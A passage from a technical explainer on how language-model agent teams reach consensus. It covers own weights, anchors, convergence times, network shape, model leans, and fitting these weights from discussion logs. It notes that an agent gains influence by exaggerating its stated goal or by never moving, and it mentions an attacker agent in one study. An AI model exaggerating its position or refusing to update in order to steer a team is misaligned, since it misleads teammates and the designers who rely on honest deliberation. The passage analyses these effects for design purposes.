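If agent 1 had started at 69, it would have been within the threshold from the beginning and the team would have agreed on 37.3. Agent 1 could therefore gain nearly 18 points by claiming to want 80 when it wanted 69. A designer who copies this procedure for agents with competing goals gives them a strong reason to exaggerate what they want.

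### Limiting a teammate that never moves

An agent that never changes its belief eventually takes over a team without anchors. If the other agents have anchors, its influence stays limited however long the discussion lasts. Abedini and colleagues calculate the limit for a fully connected team of N agents in which one never moves. Let w be the fraction of their openness that the others give to that agent, and let ψ be the weight of teammates in a resting belief:

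ψ = (1 − θ)(1 − d) / [1 − (1 − θ)d]

The immovable agent's share of the average final view is then

1/N + (N − 1)wψ / {N[1 − ψ(1 − w)]}

Suppose agent 1 never moves from 80 and the others each give it a third of their openness.

| Other agents' weights | ψ | Agent 1's share of the average final view | Other agents' average belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No anchor, any own weight below one | 1 | 100% | 80.0 |
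| Anchor weight 0.2, own weight 0.25 | 0.75 | 63% | 53.3 |
| Anchor weight 0.2, own weight 0.8 | 0.44 | 41% | 37.9 |

These shares include agent 1's own final view, which makes up a quarter of the average even if the other agents give it no weight. In the last row, its belief accounts for only 21 per cent of the other three agents' views. With anchors, the others' own weights affect how far their views move as well as how quickly.

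The protection weakens if the others trust the immovable agent more. With an anchor weight of 0.2 and an own weight of 0.8, agent 1 needs more than 62.5 per cent of the others' openness to have over half the influence. With equal averaging and the same anchor weight, it needs only 17 per cent.

An agent's share also depends on the network. In a star with the stronger setting, agent 1's share is 58 per cent if it is the hub and 33 per cent if it is not. Adding agents with equal peer weights to a fully connected team reduces an immovable agent's share towards zero. But an immovable hub keeps at least 44 per cent however large the star becomes, because the other agents receive views only from it.

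### Which starting beliefs to protect

An anchor protects whatever the agent started with. Abedini and colleagues suggest that for a language model this could be its system prompt, a bias from training or a mixture of the two. A designer usually wants to preserve an instruction from the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, but not a mistaken initial view.

If the budget figures are estimates and the true figure is 35, agent 1 ends 24 points off with an anchor weight of 0.2 and an own weight of 0.8. Plain averaging would leave it only 5 points off.

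If four equally accurate agents make independent errors, this anchored setting reduces each agent's error variance to 43 per cent of its starting value, compared with 25 per cent under plain averaging. The mean of the final views is equally accurate in both cases. Anchoring estimates therefore does little harm if the team takes the mean of its final views, but it makes the result less reliable if a designated member decides.

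Many starting beliefs combine an instruction with an estimate. Agent 1's principal may have asked for 60 per cent, and the agent may have raised this to 80 because it expected too many defects. The anchor can differ from the starting belief, and Proskurnikov and Tempo treat the two as separate quantities. If code anchors agent 1 to 60 and the others to their starting beliefs, agent 1 settles at 47.1, and its starting belief of 80 has no effect on the result. When an agent receives new evidence about an estimate, code can move the anchor to the revised estimate, but a teammate's disagreement alone is not a reason to move it.

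Anchors suit goals that an agent may trade off against others, but not firm limits. If agent 1's principal will accept nothing below 60, an anchor at 80 is not enough, because the agent settles at 59.4. Code can enforce the limit by replacing any lower figure with 60. In a team without anchors, every agent then ends at 60, because agent 1 stops there and the others keep moving towards it. If all four agents have anchor weights of 0.2 and own weights of 0.8, the others settle at 40.1, 35.3 and 25.6. The mean of the final views is then only 40.3, so the limit has to apply to the closing rule as well.

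## Working out how many rounds agreement takes

The weights that determine whose view prevails also determine how long the team takes to agree. A designer can calculate the number of rounds in advance because, under repeated averaging, the disagreement splits into parts that each shrink by a fixed factor per round, and the slowest-shrinking part determines how many rounds are needed.

### How disagreement shrinks

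Suppose agents 1 to 4 of the budget team sit in a ring in that order, and each hears its two neighbors. Their starting beliefs are the sum of the mean and three simple patterns of disagreement.

| Part | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Agent 1 against agent 3 | +25 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| Agent 2 against agent 4 | 0 | +15 | 0 | −15 |
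| Neighbours against each other | +15 | −15 | +15 | −15 |
| Starting belief | 80 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

If the agents gave their own beliefs no weight, each would adopt the average of its two neighbours. In the second row, agents 1 and 3 have only neighbours at zero, so both go to zero and the pattern vanishes in one round. The third row vanishes the same way. In the fourth row, every agent's neighbours hold the opposite number, so the pattern changes sign but doesn't shrink. One round therefore multiplies the four parts by 1, 0, 0 and −1. These multipliers are the eigenvalues of the peer weights, and μ stands for any one of them.

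When every agent has the same own weight d, it keeps a share d of each pattern and takes the rest from its neighbours, so the multiplier becomes

d + (1 − d)μ

At an own weight of 0.8, the multipliers for the three patterns are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. After one round, agent 1's belief is 40 + 20 + 9 = 69, the same value the averaging rule gives directly.

The mean always has a multiplier of 1. Of the other multipliers, the one furthest from zero is the second eigenvalue, λ. *Fast Linear Iterations for Distributed Averaging* (Xiao and Boyd, 2004) proves that, for weights that keep the mean fixed, |λ| is the fraction of the disagreement that remains after each round in the long run. The disagreement then halves every ln 2 / (−ln |λ|) rounds. Under a logarithmic pool, the same numbers apply to the gaps between the agents' log-odds.

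### A budget of rounds and messages

In the fully connected team, the deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the deviations of an agent's three teammates average −1/3 of its own. Every pattern of disagreement therefore has a μ of −1/3, which gives the earlier formula λ = (4d − 1)/3. The next table shows how long the budget team takes to bring its figures within 5 points of one another. Each belief one agent sends to another counts as one message.

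| Own weight | λ | Halving time in rounds | Rounds to within 5 points | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0 | Full agreement in one round | 1 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.9 | 4 | 48 |
| 0.8 | 0.733 | 2.2 | 9 | 108 |
| 0.9 | 0.867 | 4.8 | 19 | 228 |
| 0.95 | 0.933 | 10 | 39 | 468 |

For the row for 0.8, the starting spread of 70 points is 14 times the tolerance of 5. The number of rounds is ln 14 / (−ln 0.733) = 8.5, so the team needs nine. Each of the four agents sends its belief to three others, which makes 12 messages a round and 108 in total. If each update takes one call to a language model, the discussion uses 36 calls.

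Tightening the tolerance adds fairly few rounds. At an own weight of 0.8, bringing the figures within 1 point instead of 5 takes 14 rounds instead of 9. Raising the own weight adds more. At high own weights, the halving time is roughly half a round divided by the openness, so halving the openness about doubles the length of the discussion, whether or not the extra rounds improve the answer.

A designer with a fixed number of rounds can work backwards to find the largest own weight that still brings the team close enough to agreement. To bring the budget team within 5 points in five rounds, λ can be at most (1/14)^(1/5) = 0.59, which allows an own weight of up to 0.69. These figures hold when code computes the updates. Language models that follow written instructions may take more or fewer rounds.

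One agent with a high own weight can slow the whole team. Suppose agent 1 has an own weight of 0.9 and the other three have 0.6. In each round, agent 1 moves a tenth of the way toward its teammates' average, and their average moves two fifteenths of the way toward agent 1. Each round therefore multiplies the gap by 0.767, and the team needs nine rounds to get within 5 points, compared with four if agent 1 also used 0.6. If the other three respond by raising their own weights to 0.9, the team needs 19.

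### When own weight speeds agreement

In the table, agents agree fastest with the lowest own weight, but an own weight can also be too low. If two agents hear only each other, their disagreement has a μ of −1, so λ = 2d − 1. With no own weight, λ is −1 and they swap views forever. With an own weight of 0.25, λ is −0.5, so agents 1 and 4 go from 80 and 10 to 27.5 and 62.5. Each passes the midpoint, but they end up closer together. At 0.5, they agree on 45 in one round. Above 0.5, they don't overshoot, and more own weight slows them down.

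On the ring of four, the multipliers are d for the two opposite pairs and 2d − 1 for the neighbours' pattern. Raising the own weight from zero damps the neighbours' pattern but preserves more of the other two. The best common value is one third, where the multipliers are 1/3 and −1/3 and the halving time is 0.6 rounds. In general, if μ_high and μ_low are the highest and lowest eigenvalues of the peer weights, leaving out the 1 that belongs to the mean, the fastest common own weight is

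d* = −(μ_high + μ_low) / (2 − μ_high − μ_low)

This gives a best own weight of one half for two agents, one third for the ring and one quarter for the fully connected four. If μ_high and μ_low add up to more than zero, the best own weight is zero, and any increase slows agreement.

Giving each agent's own belief a weight d of at least one half prevents this kind of overshooting in any network with two-way links and equal peer weights. Every μ is at least −1, so d + (1 − d)μ is at least 2d − 1, which is zero or more when d is at least one half. Bielous and Meir (2026), in *Interlacing Committees with Edge-Expansion*, use this property to simplify their analysis. They average an existing rule with one in which nobody moves, so every agent's own weight is at least one half and each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 + λ)/2.

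One-way links are an exception. If three agents each hear only the next one around a loop, their beliefs can overshoot the final value and then return to it, even when each agent gives its own belief a weight of 0.6. This happens because the disagreement travels around the loop as it shrinks.

### The shape of the network

The next table keeps every own weight at 0.8 and changes only who hears whom.

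| Network | λ | Halving time | Rounds to within 5 points | Messages | Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone hears everyone | 0.733 | 2.2 | 9 | 108 | 40.0 |
| Ring | 0.8 | 3.1 | 11 | 88 | 40.0 |
| Star with agent 1 as hub | 0.8 | 3.1 | 9 | 54 | 53.3 |
| Two pairs joined by one link | 0.9 | 6.6 | 23 | 138 | 38.3 |

The star uses half as many messages as the full network for the same number of rounds, but it gives its hub half of the influence. The ring and the star have the same halving time and take different numbers of rounds here only because the budget team's disagreement divides differently among the patterns. In the network with two pairs, agents 1 and 2 hear each other, as do agents 3 and 4, and the only link between the pairs is between agents 2 and 3. This network has one of the lowest message counts per round, but it takes so many rounds that its total is the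 highest.

Bottlenecks matter more as teams grow. Eight agents might be split into two committees of four, where everyone hears the rest of their own committee and one agent from each committee also hears its counterpart in the other. At an own weight of 0.8, the disagreement takes 30 rounds to halve, compared with 2.7 rounds if all eight hear one another. After a few rounds, most of the remaining disagreement is between the committees, and it can shrink only through the single link.

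Bielous and Meir measure bottlenecks by edge expansion. For every group containing at most half of the network, they divide the number of links leaving the group by its size and take the smallest result. The expansion is 1/4 for the two committees and 4 for the full network of eight. They show that for an n-member network with expansion h, the time to consensus is at least of order n/h and at most of order n² log n / h². They study voters who share approved candidates rather than software agents, but they use the same averaging model. The two bounds are far apart, so expansion is better for comparing designs than for setting a number of rounds.

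Own weight makes a bottleneck worse in a predictable way. The multiplier formula rearranges to

1 − λ = (1 − d)(1 − μ)

When μ is close to 1, the number of rounds is therefore nearly proportional to 1/(1 − d). With no own weight, the two committees would halve their disagreement in 5.8 rounds, and with an own weight of 0.8 they would take about five times as long. Much smaller own weights slow agreement much less. *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Control* considers agents that average their neighbours' views equally, and finds that having each agent also count itself once slows the process by a factor of at most about two. An agent with at least one neighbour then gives itself at most half the weight.

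### The fastest averaging weights

Control theorists have searched for the weights that bring a given network to the mean fastest. Xiao and Boyd showed that if linked agents must give each other equal weight, a computer can reliably find these weights by solving a semidefinite program, a standard type of optimisation problem. They tested the method on a random network of 50 nodes and 200 links. With the simplest rule, which gives every link a weight of one divided by the largest number of neighbours any node has, disagreement took 34 rounds to fall to 37 per cent of its size. A close variant of Metropolis weights took 19.1 rounds, the best single weight for all links took 18.4, and the optimal weights took 9.7.

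The best single link weight needs no optimisation software. It depends on the eigenvalues of the Laplacian, a matrix that records who is connected to whom. *Topology for Distributed Inference on Graphs* gives the resulting second eigenvalue as

λ = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

where γ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplacian divided by the largest. For a team of four, this produces the following settings, all of which end at the plain mean.

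| Network | Weight on each link | Own weights | λ | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone hears everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | Full agreement in one round |
| Ring | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Star | 0.4 | −0.2 for the hub, 0.6 for the others | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Two pairs joined by one link | 0.5 | 0 in the middle, 0.5 at the ends | 0.71 | 2.0 |

In these settings, only the star's outer agents give their own beliefs more than half the weight. The star's hub gives its own belief a *negative* weight, and many of the optimal weights in Xiao and Boyd's larger network were also negative. With a negative weight, beliefs are no longer guaranteed to stay within their starting range. If the hub started at 10 and the other three agents at 80, the hub's next belief would be 94.

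The fastest weights are therefore a benchmark for measuring how much self-reliance slows agreement, not a guide to how self-reliant an agent should be. If every agent in the star must give its own belief a weight of at least one half and all four must have equal influence, no link can carry a weight of more than one sixth. The halving time is then 3.8 rounds, nearly three times as long as with the fastest weights.

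Agents can also agree faster when some have more influence than others. *Improving Convergence Rate of Distributed Consensus Through Asymmetric Weights* (2012) shows that on lines and grids, weights that favour one direction keep the convergence rate above a fixed minimum however large the network becomes. Suppose twenty agents are arranged in a line, and each agent between the two ends gives its own belief a weight of 0.6. If these agents give each neighbour 0.2, disagreement takes about 140 rounds to halve, compared with about 12 if they give 0.3 to the left neighbour and 0.1 to the right. But with the uneven weights, each agent has only a third of the influence of the one on its left, so the leftmost agent's initial belief gets two thirds of the weight in the consensus.

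A team on a ring can avoid that trade by changing its own weights between rounds. If all four agents use an own weight of zero in the first round, their beliefs become 25, 55, 25 and 55. If they then use one half in the second round, they all reach 40. The first round removes the differences within the two pairs of opposite agents, and the second removes the remaining difference between neighbours. No constant own weight can match this, because the first step needs a weight of zero and the second needs one half.

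### Openness that shrinks over time

A designer may instead want agents to listen early and hold firm later. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) modeled people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear, and let the weight on their own beliefs change from round to round. Suppose code multiplies every agent's openness by a common factor that varies over the rounds. By Eger's restatement of their theorem, if these factors add up to infinity and the team would converge without them, it converges to the same beliefs with them, though perhaps much later.

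In the fully connected budget team, if every agent's openness in a round is o, that round multiplies the disagreement by 1 − (4/3)o. Multiplying these factors over all the rounds gives the fraction of the initial disagreement that remains.

| Openness in successive rounds | Total openness | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 … | Infinite | Within 5 points after 9 rounds |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.067, 0.05 … (0.2 divided by the round number) | Infinite | Within 5 points after about 8,600 rounds |
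| 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 … (halving each round) | 0.4 | Never within 5 points |

In the last row, the agents settle at 62.2, 40, 34.5 and 23.4, with 55 per cent of the original disagreement left. They have no anchors, and each always gives its own belief a weight below one, but the weight left for the others' beliefs is too small to close the gap. *Opinion Dynamics with Decaying Confidence* (2009) cites earlier work for the observation that agents who harden their positions may fail to reach consensus.

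The middle row does reach agreement in theory, but it takes more rounds than any team could run. Wang (2016), in *An Opinion Dynamics Model with Increasing Self-Confidence*, finds the same kind of slowdown when agents gain confidence with each interaction. Disagreement then falls as a power of the number of rounds instead of by a fixed fraction per round. For the budget team, each halving of the disagreement takes about 13 times as many rounds as the team has already used.

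Agents have less room to put more weight on their own beliefs over time when the links between them come and go, because information may have to cross several links in turn, and each low weight on the way reduces its influence. *On Increasing Self-Confidence in Non-Bayesian Social Learning over Time-Varying Directed Graphs* (2018) considers such networks with agents that also receive new observations. If the links from B rounds have to be combined to connect the whole team, it is enough for the weight on teammates to fall more slowly than one over the Bth root of the round number. With B equal to 3, this condition lets that weight fall to about a tenth of its first value by round 1,000, but not to a thousandth.

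*Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) proves that a group can still learn the truth when its agents combine opinions in different ways and change their methods, including their weights, over time. The group can't learn faster than a hypothetical agent that receives the most informative signal in every round.

The theorem about an unchanged limit applies only if all the agents harden together. If agent 1 alone halves its openness each round while the others stay at 0.2, the team still agrees, but on 62.5 instead of 40. So an agent that can choose its own schedule has the same incentive to close itself off as one that can choose a fixed weight for its own belief.

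### How anchors change the time

Anchors usually bring a team to its rest point sooner because, in Abedini and colleagues' update rule, each round also multiplies the current beliefs by one minus the anchor weight. If all agents have the same anchor weight θ, each round multiplies the distance from the rest point by (1 − θ)λ.

For the budget team at an own weight of 0.8, an anchor weight of 0.2 reduces this factor from 0.733 to 0.587 and the halving time from 2.2 rounds to 1.3. Agent 1 then takes six rounds to come within 1 point of its resting belief of 59.4. Without anchors, it takes 12 rounds to come within 1 point of 40, partly because its belief has further to move.

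Anchoring shortens the halving time more when own weights are high. At an own weight of 0.95, an anchor weight of 0.2 cuts the halving time from 10 rounds to 2.4. Since |λ| can't exceed 1, giving every agent that anchor weight keeps the halving time to at most 3.1 rounds in any network. It even makes two agents settle when they would otherwise swap views forever, with agents 1 and 4 ending at 48.9 and 41.1.

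A weak anchor on only one agent has the opposite effect. With an anchor weight of 0.01 on agent 1 and own weights of 0.8, the four agents first come together near 40. They then move toward 80, taking about 280 rounds to halve the remaining distance. A designer who watched only the first 20 rounds would probably think the team had finished.

The test for ending the discussion therefore has to suit the weights. A common test stops the discussion when no agent moves by more than a point in a round. At an own weight of 0.99 and without anchors, agent 1 moves only half a point in the first round, so this test would end the discussion after that round with the beliefs still 69 points apart. A team without anchors should stop when the spread of its beliefs is small enough. If every agent has a substantial anchor, the spread may never become small, so movement is the better test.

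## Giving language-model agents an own weight and checking that it holds

The influence shares and numbers of rounds calculated so far apply to language-model agents only if each agent gives its own belief the weight its designer chose. The designer can state that weight in the prompt and test whether the model follows it, or store the belief outside the model and have code apply the weight.

### Stating the weight in the prompt

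Yazici and colleagues tested the first approach with teams of 20 agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each team discussed one of eight topics, such as bitcoin, veganism or remote work, for 80 rounds. An opening prompt made each agent strongly for, strongly against or neutral. A second prompt, repeated after every round, described the agent as stubborn or open-minded and stated its own weight, 0.80 or 0.60. The agent then read its own last statement and its neighbours' statements and wrote a new one. GPT-5-nano scored the stance of every statement, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

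Stating the percentages in the prompt brought the agents' final scores closer together. The standard deviation of those scores averaged 0.083 in 315 discussions with the percentages and 0.165 in 108 discussions that kept the stubborn and open-minded characters but left out the percentages.

Yazici and colleagues also tested the speed of agreement. To get a wider range of second eigenvalues, they ran another 113 discussions in which the stubborn agents' own weight varied from 65 to 90 per cent. The average number of rounds the disagreement took to halve closely followed the halving-time formula. This helps a designer who has to plan the number of rounds. It is weaker evidence that agents kept to their own weights, because the second eigenvalue also depends on who hears whom, and the match could come largely from better-connected teams agreeing sooner. The comparison doesn't show whether an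 agent told to keep 80 per cent of its opinion kept 80 per cent or 70.

The theory failed to predict where the teams ended up. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the final views into for, neutral and against, the influence shares predicted the right class 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. With only two classes, for and against, they were right 60 per cent of the time. The typical error was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers drew starting positions evenly from the three stances, so an average of 20 of them usually lies near neutral. An error that large suggests that many teams ended well to one side of neutral.

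Which side it was depended heavily on the topic. In 150 discussions of bitcoin and veganism, most of the agents began on the same side. Teams that began against bitcoin tended to stay against it, but teams that began in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, teams drifted the other way, towards favouring it. The model seems to have a trained-in lean on these topics, meaning a view it drifts towards regardless of the starting belief its prompt assigns. Yazici and colleagues report similar patterns with other models, though in less detail.

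### How a lean can change the result but not the speed

It may seem odd that a theory could predict the speed of agreement and miss the result. A small lean is enough to cause this. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, add one to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. If b is the view the model leans towards and ℓ is the weight of that lean in each round, the update becomes

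x_i(t+1) = θ_i x_i(0) + ℓb + (1 − θ_i − ℓ)[d_i x_i(t) + (1 − d_i) Σ_j c_ij x_j(t)]

The term ℓb is the same for every agent, so it cancels when one agent's belief is subtracted from another's. Without anchors, the disagreement still shrinks by a fixed factor each round, (1 − ℓ)λ instead of λ. But the lean also pulls the team's mean toward b each round, with nothing to counteract it.

Suppose the four agents on the budget team each have an own weight of 0.8 and no anchor. They all run on a model that leans towards spending 20 per cent on testing, and this lean has a weight of only 0.05.

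| Round | Spread without the lean | Spread with the lean | Mean without the lean | Mean with the lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 11.5 | 40 | 35.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 40 | 32.0 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20.3 |

The lean only shortens the halving time from 2.2 rounds to 1.9, but by round 80 it has almost completely replaced the team's starting beliefs. In a ten-round test, the team would end in close agreement but would have moved only 8 of the 20 points it would eventually move.

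Anchors limit the damage. If every agent has the same anchor weight θ, the starting beliefs together make up this share of each agent's resting view:

θ / (θ + ℓ)

With an anchor weight of 0.2 and the same lean, the share is 80 per cent and the budget team's mean settles at 36. The own weight is not in the formula, so raising that weight does not protect the starting beliefs from a lean in the long run.

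### Keeping the belief outside the model

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) store each agent's belief as two running counts, one of evidence for a proposal and one of evidence against it. The belief is the first count divided by the total. When an agent speaks, code turns its belief into a phrase, from "completely opposed" to "completely committed", and a language model writes a comment to match. A second model call, the appraiser, reads the comment and returns a number e from 0 to 1 for how strongly it supports the proposal. A formula then updates the listeners' counts, so the model never changes a belief directly.

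The designer controls each agent through one number, κ, the total of its two counts at the start. With each comment the agent hears, 30 per cent of the evidence it has gathered since the start fades, and the new comment adds one unit. Once the total has settled, the update amounts to

next belief = 0.7 × current belief + 0.3 × [s × starting belief + (1 − s) × e], with s = 0.3κ / (0.3κ + 1)

Akbar and colleagues call κ stubbornness, but once the counts settle, the agent's current belief always gets a weight of 0.7, whatever the value of κ. κ determines how the other 0.3 is divided between the agent's starting belief and what it hears, so in practice it anchors the agent to its starting belief. This anchoring depends on the fading. When the researchers switched the fading off, evidence kept accumulating, the starting beliefs lost their influence, and teams that had stayed divided moved to near-consensus.

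The researchers tested the layer on teams of 20 agents that debated whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads. To check whether the chosen stubbornness, κ, stayed the same after beliefs were turned into words and back, they estimated it from how far each listener moved, given what the speaker actually believed. They did this for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

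| κ set by the researchers | Starting belief's share at rest | κ recovered, range over four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 55% | 2.5 to 3.8 |
| 16 | 83% | 12.1 to 14.8 |
| 32 | 91% | 25.3 to 30.0 |

The estimates put the seven settings the researchers tried in the right order for every model, but nearly all were too low. The comments tended to read as more extreme than the beliefs behind them, so listeners seemed more easily moved than they were. Code applies κ exactly, so this tests how much distortion the words add, not whether a model obeys a weight.

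The distortion can be serious when nothing anchors the agents. In teams with a κ of 0.1, the starting beliefs averaged 0.50. The GPT-5.4 team settled at 0.50 and the GPT-5.4 mini team at 0.44, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended at 0.15 and Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. Akbar and colleagues invented the town so that no model would have a strong view of the question. They trace the drift to one-sided errors in writing and reading beliefs. For example, with Claude, a mild belief of 0.35 reached the listeners as 0.24.

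Small errors of this kind build up in the same way as a lean. If every message in the budget team comes across 2 points too low and the own weights are 0.8, the team's mean falls by 0.4 points a round for as long as the discussion lasts. With an anchor weight of 0.2 as well, it falls by 1.6 points in total and stops. In Akbar and colleagues' experiments too, when some agents had a κ of 16, the final beliefs stayed close to the predicted rest points, with an R² of 0.93 to 0.99. (R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

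A team that only needs to combine numbers can avoid the problem by having its agents send only numbers, but then the agents can't learn from one another's arguments. If the arguments matter, the agents can exchange text while code pools the numbers, provided the text doesn't also change the numbers.

### Measuring the weight an agent uses

Where the model does the updating, a designer has to estimate the own weight from the agents' behaviour. The first step is to ask every agent for its belief in each round, always with the same question, and log the answer next to the teammates' beliefs that the agent saw. The next is to find the numbers a, h, θ and g that best fit this equation across all agents and rounds:

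x_i(t+1) = a x_i(t) + h p_i(t) + θ x_i(0) + g

Here p_i(t) is the average of the beliefs the agent heard. Least squares, the usual method, picks the four numbers that minimize the sum of squared errors. The own weight is then a/(a + h), the anchor weight is θ, and the lean has weight ℓ = 1 − a − h − θ and points to g/ℓ.

One round isn't enough to separate a from θ, because in the first round an agent's current belief is its starting belief. Several rounds from the same starting beliefs may not be enough either, because a bias from training can produce the same log as averaging. In the budget team, with own weights of 0.8, agent 1 goes from 80 to 69.3 in the first round and agent 4 from 10 to 18. The figures would be exactly the same, in that round and every later one, if the agents ignored one another and each moved 26.7 per cent of the way towards a trained-in bias of 40 every round.

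The designer has to change the starting beliefs to separate the two explanations. If agent 1 starts at 20 instead of 80, a team that averages will settle at 25, while a team that leans toward 40 will still end up there. Yazici and colleagues did this for bitcoin and veganism by running discussions with lopsided starting positions.

The last step is to test the fitted numbers on runs not used in the fitting, preferably with new starting positions. The fit should be scored on how well it predicts *changes* in belief. When own weights are high, beliefs change little between rounds, so even a useless forecast looks good if it is scored on the beliefs themselves. In the budget team's first round, with own weights of 0.8, a forecast that no one's belief will change has an R² of 0.87 on beliefs and zero on changes. With own weights of 0.95, its R² on beliefs is above 0.99.

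A simple equation is also safer than a detailed one. Probine and colleagues fitted a separate weight for every pair of linked agents, which improved the fit to the training runs but made little or no difference on new ones. Random errors in the logged beliefs usually make the fitted own weight too low, because they look like changes of mind that the next round reverses.

### Three fits that disagree

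Three studies from 2026 fitted models of this kind to language-model teams and reached different conclusions about what keeps an agent's view from changing.

| | Abedini and colleagues | Probine and colleagues | *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Multiple-choice questions | Climate change, vaccines, gun control | Diagnosis from a list of symptoms |
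| Source of the starting belief | The agent's own answer, except for the attacker | A stance assigned in the prompt | The agent's own answer |
| Measure of belief | Probabilities the agent reports | Similarity of its posts to texts for and against | Probabilities the agent reports |
| Test data | Later rounds of the same discussion | Discussions with new mixes of stances | A new run of the same case |
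| What explained the beliefs | An anchor on the starting belief | A lean shared by all agents | A hidden anchor, clearly for one model of three |

Abedini and colleagues found that the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model described their ten-round discussions well, with an R² between 0.85 and 0.98 depending on the language model and the questions. When they fitted it to rounds 0 to 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10, R² was between 0.77 and 0.97. These scores are for the beliefs themselves, and most of the teams had settled before round ten, so a forecast of no further change might also have done well on the last three rounds.

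Probine and colleagues simulated groups of 30 agents built on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. Adding an anchor on the starting belief to plain averaging barely improved the predictions. Adding a lean cut the error in the group's predicted mean by as much as 88 per cent. The reduction was at least 81 per cent on all three topics for Llama and 56 to 66 per cent for Qwen. The lean made the predictions slightly worse in one case, Gemma on climate change.

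The next table gives the range of each fitted weight across the three topics. Its last column shows θ/(θ + ℓ) computed from the same weights.

| Model | Own current view | Neighbours | Starting view | Lean | Share of resting view from starting views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.17–0.37 | 1–4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.65–0.67 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.26–0.31 | 6–12% |
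| Qwen3 | 0.61–0.70 | 0.05–0.17 | 0.00 | 0.20–0.27 | 0–2% |

Probine and colleagues warn that the apparently substantial own weight in the first column depends on how they divided time into steps. Their agents posted at random moments, and an agent that didn't post during a step kept its old score. An agent that was silent in 60 per cent of steps, and kept nothing of its old view whenever it did post, would show an own weight of 0.6. The prompt for each new post contained the agent's assigned stance and some of its neighbours' posts, so much of the fitted own weight may come from steps in which agents didn't post.

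The low weight on starting views is more surprising because the prompt repeated the assigned stance every time. The researchers acknowledge that part of the lean may come from how they scored the posts. Scoring is unlikely to explain all of it, since Yazici and colleagues found a similar drift with a different model and scoring method.

*Hidden Anchors* examined a third kind of discussion, in which three copies of a model, arranged in a one-way ring, named the most likely diseases for a set of symptoms. Each agent saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's. Over five rounds, the probability given to the correct disease often rose above any agent's starting value, which neither plain averaging nor an anchor on the starting belief can produce. It rose more than 10 points above the starting range in 77 per cent of discussions with Llama-3.1-70B, 23 per cent with Qwen3-32B and 27 per cent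 with gpt-oss-20b.

The paper explains this with a hidden anchor, a separate belief for each agent that the researchers infer from the log and that keeps pulling the agent's answers toward it. The pull was about equally strong in all three models, but Llama's anchors lay far outside the starting range, while the other models' anchors lay close to it. On new runs, adding the hidden anchor raised the R² for predicting changes in Llama's beliefs from 0.05 to 0.44. It made no real difference for Qwen (0.08 against 0.10) and made the predictions for gpt-oss much worse. Each discussion had only five steps per agent, so the estimates for single agents are very uncertain.

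Other mechanisms could also move beliefs outside their starting range. In the paper's example of a COVID case, the agents began with nearly the same beliefs, and the probability rose from 0.60 to 0.93. Agents that treat a teammate's agreement as fresh evidence would become more confident in the same way, even without a hidden belief.

The clearest reason the three studies disagree is that their agents' starting beliefs came from different sources. An agent that answers a question for itself starts from whatever its training suggests, so an anchor on its starting belief and a trained-in lean move its answer in much the same direction. This was the case for Abedini and colleagues' honest agents. When a prompt assigns an agent a stance that its training does not support, the two effects conflict, and in Probine and colleagues' discussions the lean had the stronger effect. The results for Qwen3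 support this reading. It was among the best fits for the starting-belief model on multiple-choice questions, but it kept almost nothing of its assigned stance on contested topics, although the two studies may have used different sizes of Qwen3.

The results also varied by model. Llama 3.1 gained the most from a lean on contested topics, and its diagnoses strayed furthest from their starting range. Probine and colleagues suggest that newer models may attend more closely to the current conversation, but they note that three models are too few to establish this.

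### How much weight models give their own answers unprompted

An own weight stated in a prompt may not fully replace the weight a model would give its own answer by default. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured this default with questions about the latitude of cities. The model chose between two answers, received advice that supposedly came from another model of known accuracy, and then chose again. The researchers showed the model its first answer in half of the conditions and hid it in the other half.

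Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the first answer, these rates were 39 and 85 per cent. Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 points, even though this added no information.

The model also overreacted to advice that contradicted it. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. When the answer was visible, the factor was 2.0 after allowing for the boost in confidence. Advice that agreed with the model changed its confidence by about the right amount.

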